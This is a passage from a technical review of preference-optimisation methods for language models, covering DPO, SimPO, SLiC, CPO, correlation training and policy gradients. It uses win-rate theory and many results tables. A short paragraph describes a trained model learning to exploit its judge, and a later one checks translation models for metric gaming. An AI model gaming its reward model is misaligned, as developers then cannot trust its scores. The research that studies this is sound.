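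Quality was measured on sampled responses to 433 prompts, some of which asked for coding, reasoning or a response of a given length. A private reward model scored each response and a competitor's response, and the sigmoid of the difference in scores gave the probability of winning. The main competitor was GPT-3.5-Turbo, but comparisons with stronger models such as GPT-4o gave similar results.

Win probability rose with preferred likelihood up to a point and then fell. A quadratic curve fitted the results with about 24% less error than a straight line for the 7B model, and 26% less for the 35B model. An extra parameter always improves a fit, but rarely by that much. However, checkpoints from the same run are not independent, which weakens this evidence. The best models also did not have the largest gap between preferred and dispreferred likelihoods. With DPO and IPO, very large gaps coincided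 with falling win probability after about 1,000 steps. Response length had no significant correlation with preferred likelihood, so it was not the cause.

The runs differed in method, setting and training time as well as likelihood, so the curve alone doesn't show that likelihood drives quality. Shi and colleagues came closer to testing this by adding a likelihood term of varying strength to DPO. The term barely changed the win probability when it had little effect on the likelihood of preferred responses, but when it raised that likelihood, it could push the model past the point where win probability was highest.

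Other abilities did not follow the same curve. On two sets of factual questions, NaturalQuestionsOpen and TriviaQA, models with a higher preferred likelihood gave better answers, whether Shi and colleagues scored them by word overlap or had GPT-4o judge them. Models with a lower preferred likelihood produced more varied text across prompts. Shi and colleagues argue that this variety helps a model handle unfamiliar requests up to a point, but they did not change variety independently of likelihood.

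They propose two warning signs that variety has gone too far, neither of which needs a judge. The first is that the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens stops rising and starts to fall. Suppose only two tokens compete for a position, and the one in the preferred response starts with a probability of 0.9:

| Preferred token | Rival token | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
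| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.47 |

Entropy rises as the preferred token's probability falls toward a rival's, then falls once the rival is much more likely. In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy often changed direction at about the same time as win probability. With the hinge loss, entropy kept rising, but the total probability of the ten most likely tokens fell, which is the second warning sign. The model then picks unlikely tokens more often and may switch languages mid-response. Developers would need to watch both signs, since each method triggered only one.

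### Where a likelihood term helps

If a high preferred likelihood can make a model worse, adding a likelihood term to the loss should often be a mistake. On reasoning tasks, though, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, found that it was crucial. They started from Llama 2 70B Chat and worked in rounds. For grade-school mathematics problems from the benchmark GSM8K, each round went as follows:

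1. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem.
2. A program sorted them by whether the final answer was correct.
3. The researchers formed ten pairs per problem, each with a correct and an incorrect solution.
4. The model trained on these pairs with DPO plus a length-normalised likelihood term for the correct solutions.

They used nearly the same procedure for ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and for MATH, a set of competition problems. After one round, the results were:

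| Accuracy | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions only | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| DPO with likelihood term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

On GSM8K, DPO alone made correct solutions less likely, and adding the likelihood term made them more likely. Three further rounds of training raised accuracy to 81.6%. Raising likelihood was not enough by itself, since fine-tuning on the correct solutions did worse than combining DPO with the likelihood term on all three tasks. Fine-tuning also raised the likelihood of incorrect solutions almost to that of correct ones.

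These tasks have one correct final answer, whereas most of Shi and colleagues' prompts presumably have many good responses. One possible explanation is that concentrating probability on known good responses does little harm when few answers are acceptable, and more when many are. The results on factual questions fit this explanation, as does the 2026 comparison of remedies for falling preferred likelihood, in which DPO-Positive lowered win rates on open-ended requests but improved scores on knowledge benchmarks. Pang and colleagues say it's unclear how their method would do on tasks without a clear best answer.

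*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) provides a good test because it reports two trials of the likelihood term on the same mathematics problems. The model, Gemma 1.1 7B, could run Python code while solving them. It had three epochs of supervised fine-tuning on solutions that used code before one trial, and only 100 steps before the other, enough to learn that it could use code.

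| Preparation | Preference training | GSM8K without term | GSM8K with term | MATH without term | MATH with term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 epochs | 3 rounds | 83.9% | 81.7% | 51.2% | 49.5% |
| 100 steps | 1 round | 57.8% | 61.0% | 27.9% | 30.1% |

The term hurt the well-prepared model and helped the other one. The problems have the same number of acceptable answers in both cases, so that number can't explain the reversal. In the third round, the well-prepared model was more accurate without the term, although its preferred responses had a lower average log-likelihood (−166 nats, compared with −126 with the term).

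The paper concludes that the term helps when supervised fine-tuning has left a model substantially underfitted. This fits Pang and colleagues' main result, since they started from a general chat model. But when they first fine-tuned that model on correct solutions, the term still raised GSM8K accuracy by almost 13 points, from 60.3% with DPO alone to 73.1%. Their fine-tuning was much lighter than three epochs on 510,000 solutions, so the model may still have been underfitted.

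The learning rate may matter too. *Building Math Agents* reports that DPO without the likelihood term destroyed the model's reasoning within a few steps at a high learning rate, but improved it at 0.4 times that rate or less. Pang and colleagues used a rate between these, for many more steps. The likelihood term may have protected their model from damage that a lower rate or fewer steps would have prevented. The two cases in the table also differ in the number of rounds, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of preparation.

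The number of acceptable answers may still matter, but it is not a reliable guide to when to add the term. Even a problem with one right answer has many good solutions. Pang and colleagues' term also raised the likelihood of correct solutions that came mostly from the model itself. This is close to the one case where raising likelihood provably raises the probability of a good response. The preferred responses in UltraFeedback, by contrast, came from other models.

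These experiments date from 2024, and the models are now several generations old. The 2026 experiments on remedies for displacement support some of these findings. In those experiments, a likelihood term lowered Llama 3.1 8B's win rate, and long training with DPO lowered Llama 3 8B's. But those models also date from 2024, so the results don't show how strong these effects are in current systems.

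### Why win rate has a special status

The experiments treat win rate as the standard by which to judge the other scores. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, offer a proof that this is right, given two conditions on how to score a model against a competitor:

1. *Respect preferences.* Suppose there is one prompt, the model always gives response $y$ and the competitor always gives $y_0$. The score must then be $h(P(y \succ y_0))$, where $P(y \succ y_0)$ is the probability that the judge prefers $y$ and $h$ is some strictly increasing function.
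2. *Respect prevalence.* If a model acts like model 1 in 30% of cases and like model 2 in the rest, its score must be 30% of model 1's score plus 70% of model 2's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of competitors.

The proof is short. Any model is a mixture of simple models that each always give one response, weighted by the probability of that response. The same goes for the competitor, and any set of prompts is a mixture of single prompts. The second condition therefore breaks the score into a weighted sum of simple cases, and the first condition fixes the value of each case. For a model $\pi$ and a competitor $c$, the only possible score is

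$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim c}\big[h\big(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\big].$$

With $h(p) = p$, this is the ordinary win rate.

Log-likelihood badly violates the second condition. The earlier mixture uses a good model 1% of the time and otherwise produces random tokens. The good model gives a 200-token response a log-likelihood of −100 nats, and the random one gives it −2,075. Weighting these scores by prevalence, as the condition requires, would give about −2,055. The mixture's actual log-likelihood is about −104.6, almost as good as the good model's. If the good model wins 80% of comparisons and random text wins none, the mixture's win rate is 0.8%, which reflects what users would experience.

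Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy also violate the condition, because they give a comparison full weight even if the model would almost never produce either response. Average reward satisfies the condition if the Bradley–Terry model holds, because it then equals the score with $h(p) = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$, up to a constant that depends on the competitor.

### How far to trust the premises

The conclusion depends on its conditions, and the second one excludes some reasonable goals. Suppose model 1 always solves half of a set of problems and never solves the rest, and model 2 does the reverse. Each is right 50% of the time, and so is an even mixture of the two. But a user who draws 16 samples per problem from the mixture will almost certainly get a correct solution to every problem, while either model alone fails on half of them. A score for repeated sampling must therefore rank the mixture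 above both models, which a score that averages over single outputs can't do.

In *Building Math Agents*, preference training made a single solution more likely to be correct. But with more than 16 solutions per problem, the chance that at least one was correct was about the same as before training. Averages are also a poor measure of safety if a developer would reject any model that ever gives a certain kind of dangerous answer.

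People who accept both conditions can still rank the same models differently, because the theorem singles out a family of scores that differ in the choice of $h$. Suppose each of model A's responses has a 50% chance of beating the competitor, while half of model B's responses have a 90% chance and half have 15%. B has the higher ordinary win rate, 52.5% against 50%. But with $h(p) = \log p$, which penalises near-certain losses heavily, A scores −0.69 and B scores −1.00, so A ranks higher.

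Rankings can also depend on the competitor. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no model that always gives the same one of these responses is best against every competitor. Zhang and Ranganath prove that under the Bradley–Terry model, which rules out such cycles, the best possible model is the same for every $h$ and every competitor. But the ranking of imperfect models may still depend on both, and real preferences may not follow Bradley–Terry.

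The first condition makes the judge the sole authority on quality. Zhang and Ranganath present their result as one about what preference data alone can justify. A developer who can check answers by running a program has other information. In practice, the judge is often another language model. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that such judges often miss violations of instructions and that human ratings depend on who the raters are.

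A model can also learn to exploit its judge. In Tang and colleagues' online runs, the smaller preference model guided training and the larger one determined the win rate. The win rate rose and then fell as the trained model moved away from its starting point, while the smaller preference model became less accurate on the new samples. Win rate under a flawed judge is a proxy for quality, as likelihood is, but it is measured on responses the model actually produces.

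### What the theorem implies for training

A training objective is easier to rely on if every improvement in it also improves the win rate. Zhang and Ranganath show that DPO lacks this property, even with fresh samples and a perfect judge. In one of their examples, $\beta$ is 1 and a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. Judges prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 60% of the time.

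| Model | A | B | C | DPO loss | Win rate against the starting model | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 50% | 0 |
| Model 1 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Model 2 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 70.8% | 0.86 |

Model 2 wins slightly more often and has drifted slightly less from the starting model, but model 1 has the better DPO loss because of what each model implies about B and C. Model 2 has almost stopped producing C, the worst response, so its log-ratios imply that B beats C 97% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. Model 1 implies that B beats C only 15% of the time, which is the wrong way round, but the loss penalises this error less than model 2's overconfidence. Users benefit from never seeing C, even if it loses only narrowly.

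Zhang and Ranganath also derive what happens when a developer does exactly what "raising the likelihood of good responses" suggests and fine-tunes on preferred responses. Suppose both responses in each comparison came from the starting model. If training succeeds perfectly, the new model's win rate against the starting model is

$$0.5 + 2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(a)\big],$$

where $a$ is a response's average chance of beating another response from the starting model, and the variance is over that model's responses. If all responses are equally good, there is nothing to gain.

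Even perfect likelihood training on preferred responses can't raise the win rate against the starting model above two thirds in one round, no matter how much data there is. The perfectly trained model produces responses as good as the better of two samples from the starting model, and the opponent's response is a third sample. At most one of the three can beat both of the others, and each is equally likely to do so, so the opponent wins at least a third of the time if there are no ties. Choosing training responses more strictly raises the limit; keeping the best of ten samples, for example, allows a win rate of up to 10/11, or 91%.

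### Training directly for win rate

Since win rate is the goal, it makes sense to optimise it directly. RLHF already does this for one choice of $h$ if the Bradley–Terry model holds. Zhang and Ranganath tested a range of such methods on Pythia 2.8B, with two datasets of conversations. For each dataset, they trained a judge and used it both to relabel the comparisons and to decide the final win rates. They then varied $h$, the strength of the penalty for drift, and whether the model was trained against the judge itself or a learned imitation of it. They trained the models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method.

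Win rates against the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%, and 19 of the 72 combinations made the model worse. No choice of $h$ was consistently best. RLHF fell well short of what its objective allows in theory, while fine-tuning on preferred responses did about as well as the formula predicts.

Training against the true judge did not help, so a flawed judge can't explain the shortfall. The win rate had a highly significant correlation with how far the training loss had fallen, whereas the choice of judge and the strength of the penalty had no significant effect. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that the problem is optimisation. In theory, they rank RLHF above DPO and DPO above fine-tuning on preferred responses, but they find the reverse order for how easily each method reaches its own target.

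The experiment used a small model and one reinforcement learning algorithm, so it doesn't show that optimising win rate directly must give disappointing results. Tang and colleagues trained online, using fresh samples and a simpler loss, and got better results than offline training on all four tasks. Zhang and Ranganath recommend that developers who keep using DPO choose checkpoints by win rate instead of loss. They suggest that those who train directly for win rate repeat the training with different random seeds, since a single run may fail for reasons unrelated to the objective.

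## Likelihood scores redesigned to match generation

Likelihood takes much less compute than win rate, and decoding already uses it, so some researchers have kept it as the score and tried to make it a better guide to response quality. One approach trains the model until its likelier responses are the better ones. Another changes the formula to match more closely how a model generates text.

### Teaching a model to rank its own outputs

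Fine-tuning data usually contains one target text per prompt. The model learns that this text is likely, but nothing in the data shows it which of two other plausible texts is better. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, add a training stage to supply that comparison, which they call sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC):

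1. The fine-tuned model writes several candidates for each training prompt, normally with beam search.
2. A similarity score compares each candidate with the target text, using the model's own internal representations of both.
3. For a pair of candidates, with $y_+$ closer to the target than $y_-$, training minimises

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi(y_+ \mid x) + \log \pi(y_- \mid x)\big).$$

4. A second term keeps the model close to its fine-tuned version.

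The loss reaches zero once the better candidate's log-likelihood exceeds the worse one's by $\delta$ nats. Because the loss compares the log-likelihoods themselves, rather than their changes from a reference model, it reaches zero only when the better candidate is also the more likely one. If the worse candidate starts 10 nats ahead and $\delta$ is 1, training has to move the gap by 11 nats.

Zhao and colleagues tested models of 50 million to 2 billion parameters, mostly on summarisation, and scored them by word overlap with the target texts. Without calibration, considering more candidates eventually made the output worse, as in translation. With calibration, quality kept rising up to 20 candidates, the most they tried. Calibration also made length normalisation almost unnecessary. On a set of news articles, length normalisation raised the fine-tuned model's overlap score from 39.4 to 44.7,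 but the calibrated model's only from 46.4 to 46.5.

This doesn't show that the calibrated models have good modes. Stahlberg and Byrne's beam search never returned an empty translation, even though the mode was empty for half of the sentences. SLiC compares only candidates that the model has generated, so training never directly lowers the probability of a bad output that beam search fails to find.

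Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, used the same loss with human preferences in place of similarity to a target. Their task was summarising Reddit posts, for which 64,000 human comparisons of summaries already existed. One version trained directly on those comparisons, whose summaries came from other models. The other had the fine-tuned model write eight summaries per post, and an 11-billion-parameter ranking model, trained on the human comparisons, decided which were better. The same ranking model then judged the results against summaries written by people:

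| Training of a 770-million-parameter model | Win rate | Words per summary |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.0% | 23.6 |
| Further fine-tuning on summaries people preferred | 51.7% | 31.2 |
| Further fine-tuning on the best of its own eight | 65.4% | 28.3 |
| Ranking loss on the human comparisons | 82.9% | 41.0 |
| Ranking loss on its own summaries | 86.2% | 38.0 |

Raising the likelihood of good summaries helped, especially when the model had written them itself. Raising their likelihood relative to worse summaries helped much more, although part of that gain may come from length. When the model trained directly on the human comparisons, its summaries kept getting longer without leveling off, and the 82.9% comes from a checkpoint selected using the ranking model.

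Human raters shown four summaries of each of 100 posts chose the one from the model trained with the ranking loss 73% of the time. They also preferred such summaries to those of a 6-billion-parameter RLHF model by 66% to 34%, but the two were about equal after controlling for length.

### Dividing the reward by length

SLiC compares raw likelihoods, which penalise long responses. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, build the correction for length into the reward:

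$$r(x, y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi(y \mid x),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The loss has the same form as DPO's, with this reward and a required lead $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) - \gamma\big)\big].$$

SimPO uses no reference model, which cut training time by about 20% in the SimPO paper's tests. The paper's main argument, though, is that the reward matches generation. Among the UltraFeedback pairs that a DPO-trained model ordered correctly by its own reward, the preferred response had the lower length-normalised likelihood almost half of the time. SimPO removes this mismatch by definition, since its reward is the length-normalised likelihood. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) also describes the reward as following the likelihood ranking at generation time.

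Whether it does depends on how the system generates text. Meng and colleagues point out that beam search commonly ranks its candidates by average log-likelihood. Chat systems sample instead, and as Chen and colleagues objected, it is unclear how anyone would sample from a length-normalised distribution. The difference matters for a pair like this one:

| Response | Tokens | Log-likelihood per token | Log-likelihood | SimPO reward with $\beta = 2$ |
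|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 200 | −0.5 | −100 | −1.0 |
| Dispreferred | 100 | −0.7 | −70 | −1.4 |

The model ranks the pair correctly under SimPO's reward, but a sampler is about ten trillion times as likely to produce the dispreferred response, whose sequence log-likelihood is 30 nats higher. If $\gamma$ were 1, training would continue on this pair because the preferred response leads by only 0.4, but the gradient would become small once the averages differed by much more than 0.5 nats per token. The loss does not require the preferred response to become the more likely sequence.

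That is a problem for the claim about generation, but not necessarily for the method. There are vastly more possible 200-token responses than 100-token ones, so a model can produce mostly long responses even if each one is less likely than any given short one. Neither score therefore shows whether users will get mostly long or mostly short responses.

In practice SimPO did well. The figures are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent:

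| Training | Mistral 7B, fine-tuned from the base model | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO with $\gamma = 0$ | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 |

SimPO also beat DPO by about four points on two versions of Llama 3 8B. Without length normalisation, SimPO did worse than DPO and the model wrote long, repetitive text. Meng and colleagues explain that when the preferred response is longer, a loss on raw likelihood has to inflate the probabilities of long sequences to score that response above the other.

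These results show that correcting for length is important during training. They don't show that the correction works because the score matches generation, since another correction for length might have worked as well. An experiment with $\gamma$, the required lead, counts against that explanation. As Meng and colleagues raised $\gamma$, the model ordered more held-out pairs correctly by length-normalised likelihood, but its win rate rose and then fell. The average likelihood of preferred responses also tended to fall. So a model trained on this score can get better at ranking responses by it while the responses it generates get worse.

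### Early tokens and equal lengths

Training and generation also differ in how much early tokens matter. When a model writes, its first few words constrain everything after them, and a bad start is hard to undo. The training losses count every token equally, so a few early tokens barely affect the total for a response of several hundred. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two explanations of solar panels, one about sunlight and one about mystical energy from moonbeams. DPO can separate the two by a wide margin over the full text and still leave their opening words about equally likely.

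To find where differences in quality arise, they cut the responses in 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs short at various points, had models complete the fragments, and scored the completions with a reward model. Even when the openings were very short, completions of the preferred response's opening scored higher. The gap grew with longer openings, but by less and less.

Their method, Prefix-Oriented Equal-length Training (POET), changes only the data. It cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one, then trains as usual. The length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent, were:

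| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 12.9 | 16.9 |
| DPO with POET | 24.7 | 28.4 |
| SimPO | 20.0 | 28.0 |
| SimPO with POET | 24.2 | 33.8 |

POET also removes the conflict between SimPO's ranking and the raw likelihood ranking for the earlier pair of responses. If both responses have the same number of tokens, dividing by length can't change their order. The likelihood of a fragment is also exactly the probability that a sampler begins a response with it.

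Xiao and colleagues' comparisons suggest that for DPO, most of the gain came from equalizing length, although they attribute the gains to better openings. SamPO, an earlier method that removes the effect of length by scoring a random subset of tokens from anywhere in the response, raised the Mistral model from 12.9% to 22.4%. D²PO, which gives early tokens much more weight, raised it only to 15.1%. With SimPO, which already corrects for length, SamPO didn't help and D²PO made results worse, but POET still added four points. Something besides length therefore matters there, plausibly better openings.

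The clearest case for focusing on early tokens comes from safety training, where the first words of a response often determine whether it is a refusal. The Mistral model gave safe responses to 45.2% of harmful requests after DPO and to 82.1% with POET.

The results were less consistent for models that already followed instructions well. POET raised the length-adjusted win rate of a DPO-trained Llama 3 8B Instruct from 65.9% to 70.4%, but the model's responses became a fifth shorter and its win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 36.3% to 29.1%.

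The theory behind POET has a gap too. Xiao and colleagues prove that training on equal-length fragments leads to the same best model as training on full responses if the loss includes the expected value of whatever follows each fragment. Nobody can compute that value, so POET leaves it out and reuses the labels for the full responses. This works if the better response usually has the better opening. In one dataset, where cutting preserved the order of 93.8% of pairs, POET lowered SimPO's win rate by 2.8 points. In two others, where cutting preserved the order of 98.5% and 98.9% of pairs, POET raised the win rate by 2.0 and 2.9 points. Xiao and colleagues warn that the method may not suit mathematics, where the final answer can decide which response is better.

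### Contrastive training for translation

Translations of the same sentence tend to have similar lengths, which may be why raw likelihood works better there. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, train translation models with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y_w \mid x)\big].$$

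The contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) loss has two parts. The first is DPO with a reference model that rates all responses equally, so the reference terms cancel. The second is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred translation. CPO did less well in chat. Meng and colleagues found that models trained with it produced responses about 50% longer than SimPO's, and that their length-adjusted scores on AlpacaEval 2 were lower than DPO's in all four settings tested.

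Xu and colleagues wanted an alternative to fine-tuning on human translations because human translations are often not the best available. On a neural metric, their starting model's output scored higher than the human translation for 73% of sentences translated into English. So for each source sentence they collected three translations, one each from a person, GPT-4 and their own 13-billion-parameter model, ALMA. They then used two metrics that need no reference translation to pick the best and the worst of the three.

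CPO raised ALMA's average score on one of these metrics from 82.7 to 85.7 for translations from English into five languages. Plain DPO and fine-tuning on the preferred translations both lowered it slightly. Human raters who compared 400 translations from Chinese preferred the CPO model's version in 37.5% of cases and the original model's in 22.2%, with ties in the rest.

Choosing the best of several samples by a metric is the natural competitor to this training. A system can do it every time it translates, as in best-of-N sampling or minimum Bayes risk decoding, or developers can do it once and fine-tune on the winners. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, examined the second option with the same ALMA model. They used XCOMET, a neural metric, to choose the translations, and tracked two other metrics: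 CometKiwi, also neural, and chrF, which measures overlap with a human translation. Out of English, the scores were:

| Training | XCOMET | CometKiwi | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 81.2 | 49.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the best of three systems | 92.4 | 81.7 | 50.3 |
| CPO on the best and worst of three systems | 92.8 | 83.6 | 47.7 |
| Fine-tuning on good samples from ALMA | 92.2 | 81.5 | 49.4 |
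| CPO on good and bad samples from ALMA | 92.7 | 82.9 | 49.0 |

CPO improved the neural metrics more than fine-tuning on the chosen translations did, but it reduced overlap with human translations when the candidates came from three systems. That loss mostly disappeared when all the candidates came from ALMA itself. After Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tuned the quality of the chosen and rejected samples, training on ALMA's own samples also matched the neural scores of the three-system version. The rejected samples that worked best were only moderately worse than the model's usual output.

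They also tried making the human translation the preferred one in every pair, keeping only pairs in which XCOMET rated it higher. Fine-tuning on these translations raised the model's XCOMET score to 92.4, while CPO lowered it to 87.0, well below the untrained model's score. Training a model to correctly rank responses it did not generate therefore does not guarantee better output, even when the loss also raises the likelihood of the preferred responses. All of these comparisons rely on automatic metrics, so it is uncertain how much users would notice.

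### Training likelihood to correlate with quality

CPO uses only the best and worst candidates, and ignores how far apart they are. Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, use every candidate and its score. For each source sentence they take $k$ translations, with log-likelihoods $z_i$ under the model and quality scores $q_i$ from a metric, and minimise the negative Pearson correlation between them:

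$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Pearson}} = -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{z_i - \mu_z}{\sigma_z} \cdot \frac{q_i - \mu_q}{\sigma_q},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the $k$ translations. The loss is −1 when likelihood rises in a straight line with quality, and 1 when it falls in a straight line.

On its own, this loss has a serious flaw. Take three translations of one sentence and two possible results of training:

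| Translation | Quality score | Log-likelihood before | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | −10 | −12 | −1,012 |
| Second | 90 | −12 | −10 | −1,010 |
| Third | 80 | −14 | −11 | −1,011 |
| **Correlation** | | **−0.5** | **1** | **1** |

Both results have a perfect correlation, but in result B the model has made all three translations so unlikely that it would never produce them. The loss doesn't measure what it would produce instead. DPO's loss has a similar weakness, but correlation constrains the model even less because it also ignores the size of the gaps between responses. Wu and colleagues therefore add a fine-tuning term that raises the likelihood of the highest-scoring translation.

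They trained versions of Tower, a family of language models specialised for translation. The data consisted of 2,009 English sentences for each target language. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini translated each sentence 16 times and CometKiwi-XXL, the largest version of that metric, scored the results. The table gives average scores from English into nine languages, using a smaller version of CometKiwi and XCOMET:

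| Training | Tower 7B, CometKiwi | Tower 7B, XCOMET | Tower 13B, CometKiwi | Tower 13B, XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower's own instruction tuning | 70.3 | 85.5 | 71.2 | 86.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the best of 16 | 70.8 | 85.4 | 71.6 | 86.4 |
| CPO | 72.0 | 87.2 | 71.9 | 87.1 |
| Correlation training | 72.9 | 88.0 | 73.8 | 89.3 |

Tower's own tuning used 637,000 examples. Correlation training's advantage over CPO was larger for the 13B model. It also grew with the number of candidate translations per sentence, because CPO stopped improving beyond about eight while correlation training continued to benefit. Wu and colleagues also found substantial gains when they trained on the model's own translations.

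For the human evaluation, they used a third model, TowerInstruct-Mistral-7B. Native speakers rated 200 translations per language from 0 to 6, without knowing which model had produced them:

| Target language | Before | After | New model better | New model worse | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.77 | 5.49 | 106 | 32 | 62 |
| Russian | 4.79 | 5.21 | 93 | 44 | 63 |

In Chinese, raters gave a perfect 6 to 137 translations, up from 67. This is better evidence than the metric scores, because the raters had no part in training.

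Wu and colleagues also compared correlation training with best-of-N sampling at decoding time. They used CometKiwi-XXL to select the best of up to 100 samples, then scored the selected samples with COMET, which was not used in the selection. Beam search with five beams did worse than the best of 10 samples before training, but about as well as the best of 100 after training, with a small fraction of the computation.

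The covariance identity for power sampling helps explain this. If the training carries over to the model's own translations, likelihood and quality become positively correlated within each prompt, so favouring likely output improves quality on average.

If a model's likelihood tracks quality, it can also be used to estimate how good a translation is, even one from another system. Wu and colleagues ranked about 1,000 translations per language pair by length-normalised likelihood and compared the ranking with professional translators' judgements. For English to German, fine-tuning on more good translations raised the rank correlation only from about 0.515 to 0.54, and using a larger model hardly helped. After correlation training, the 13B model's likelihood ranked translations better than a version of CometKiwi trained on human ratings. However, the test pools translations of different source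 sentences, so part of the agreement may come from the model recognising which sentences are hard to translate.

### The quality judgement behind the likelihood

In a narrow sense, these methods do make likelihood a useful measure of quality. A translation model can learn to give better translations a higher probability, and ordinary beam search then finds them without a metric or a hundred samples. Human raters noticed the difference. But the model learned what counts as better from an outside source: a target text in SLiC, a ranking model or human labels in *SLiC-HF*, and neural metrics in CPO and correlation training. Training carries any errors in that source into the likelihood.

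Wu and colleagues checked for metric gaming by training with one metric and testing with others. Scores rose on all three metrics, whichever one they trained with. Training with CometKiwi-XXL raised that metric by 3.5 points, XCOMET by 2.7 and COMET by 1.2. This rules out gaming that raises only one metric, but Kovacs and colleagues found that neural metrics tend to share biases.

Wu, Troshin and colleagues found that metrics can barely rank strong translations, so the problem gets harder as translation systems improve. Correlation training needs more than a correct ranking because it uses the exact differences in metric score between 16 translations by a capable model, and the model will learn noise if most of those differences are noise.

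In chat, the judge is usually a reward model, and its quality affects the results even when the loss stays the same. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO's results improved significantly when a stronger reward model ranked the training responses. Similarly, POET helped on one dataset but did harm on a comparable one whose labels came from a weaker reward model.

When a model has been trained to make its likelihoods informative, a high likelihood largely means that the metric or reward model used in training would probably have given the response a high score. Likelihood is therefore least useful as an independent check on these models.

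## Training and testing on sampled responses

Developers can use a judge directly instead of building its scores into likelihood. They sample responses from the current model, have the judge score them, and adjust the model towards the better ones. This still raises and lowers log-likelihoods, but unlike supervised fine-tuning, it uses the model's own responses and weights each one according to its score.

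### Weighting samples by their quality

Supervised fine-tuning moves a model's parameters along $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}[\nabla \log p(y \mid x)]$, the average gradient over responses in the data. The gradient of expected quality follows from its definition and the identity $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[q] = \sum_y q(y)\, \nabla p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[q(y)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x)\big].$$

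The average now runs over the model's own samples, and each one counts in proportion to its quality. This average is the *policy gradient*, and REINFORCE is the simplest algorithm that estimates it from samples. The formula doesn't include the gradient of $q$, so the score can come from a person, a metric or a program.

Probabilities sum to one, so $\nabla \log p$ averages to zero over the model's samples. Developers can therefore subtract a constant from the quality score $q$ without changing the expected gradient. They usually subtract the average quality, which makes the gradient estimates less noisy and lowers the probability of samples that are worse than average.

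Take the earlier prompt with two good responses, A and B, and a bad one, C, where only A is in the data. Give each response its own logit, so that training on one doesn't spill over to the others, and take one step of size 1 along each exact gradient:

| Response | Quality | Before | Logit change, maximum likelihood | After | Logit change, policy gradient | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (in the data) | 1 | 0.10 | +0.90 | 0.30 | +0.04 | 0.10 |
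| B | 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.37 | +0.20 | 0.59 |
| C | 0 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.33 | −0.24 | 0.31 |
| **Expected quality** | | **0.60** | | **0.67** | | **0.69** |

The policy gradient improves quality more with much smaller changes, because it doesn't move probability from one good response to another. But it hardly raises A's logit, because each response's logit changes by its probability times the difference between its quality and the average. If A had a probability of one in a million, the policy gradient would raise its logit by less than one millionth, while maximum likelihood would still raise it by almost 1.

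### Minimum risk training

Translation researchers used this idea well before chat models existed. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, trained models to minimise risk, here the average negative BLEU score of the model's own translations. Nobody can sum over all translations, so they approximated:

1. Ordinary maximum likelihood training supplies the starting model.
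2. For each source sentence, the model samples up to 100 translations. The human translation joins the set, and duplicates drop out.
3. Each translation in the set gets a weight proportional to $p(y \mid x)^\alpha$, with $\alpha = 0.005$.
4. Training adjusts the model to raise the weighted average BLEU of the set.

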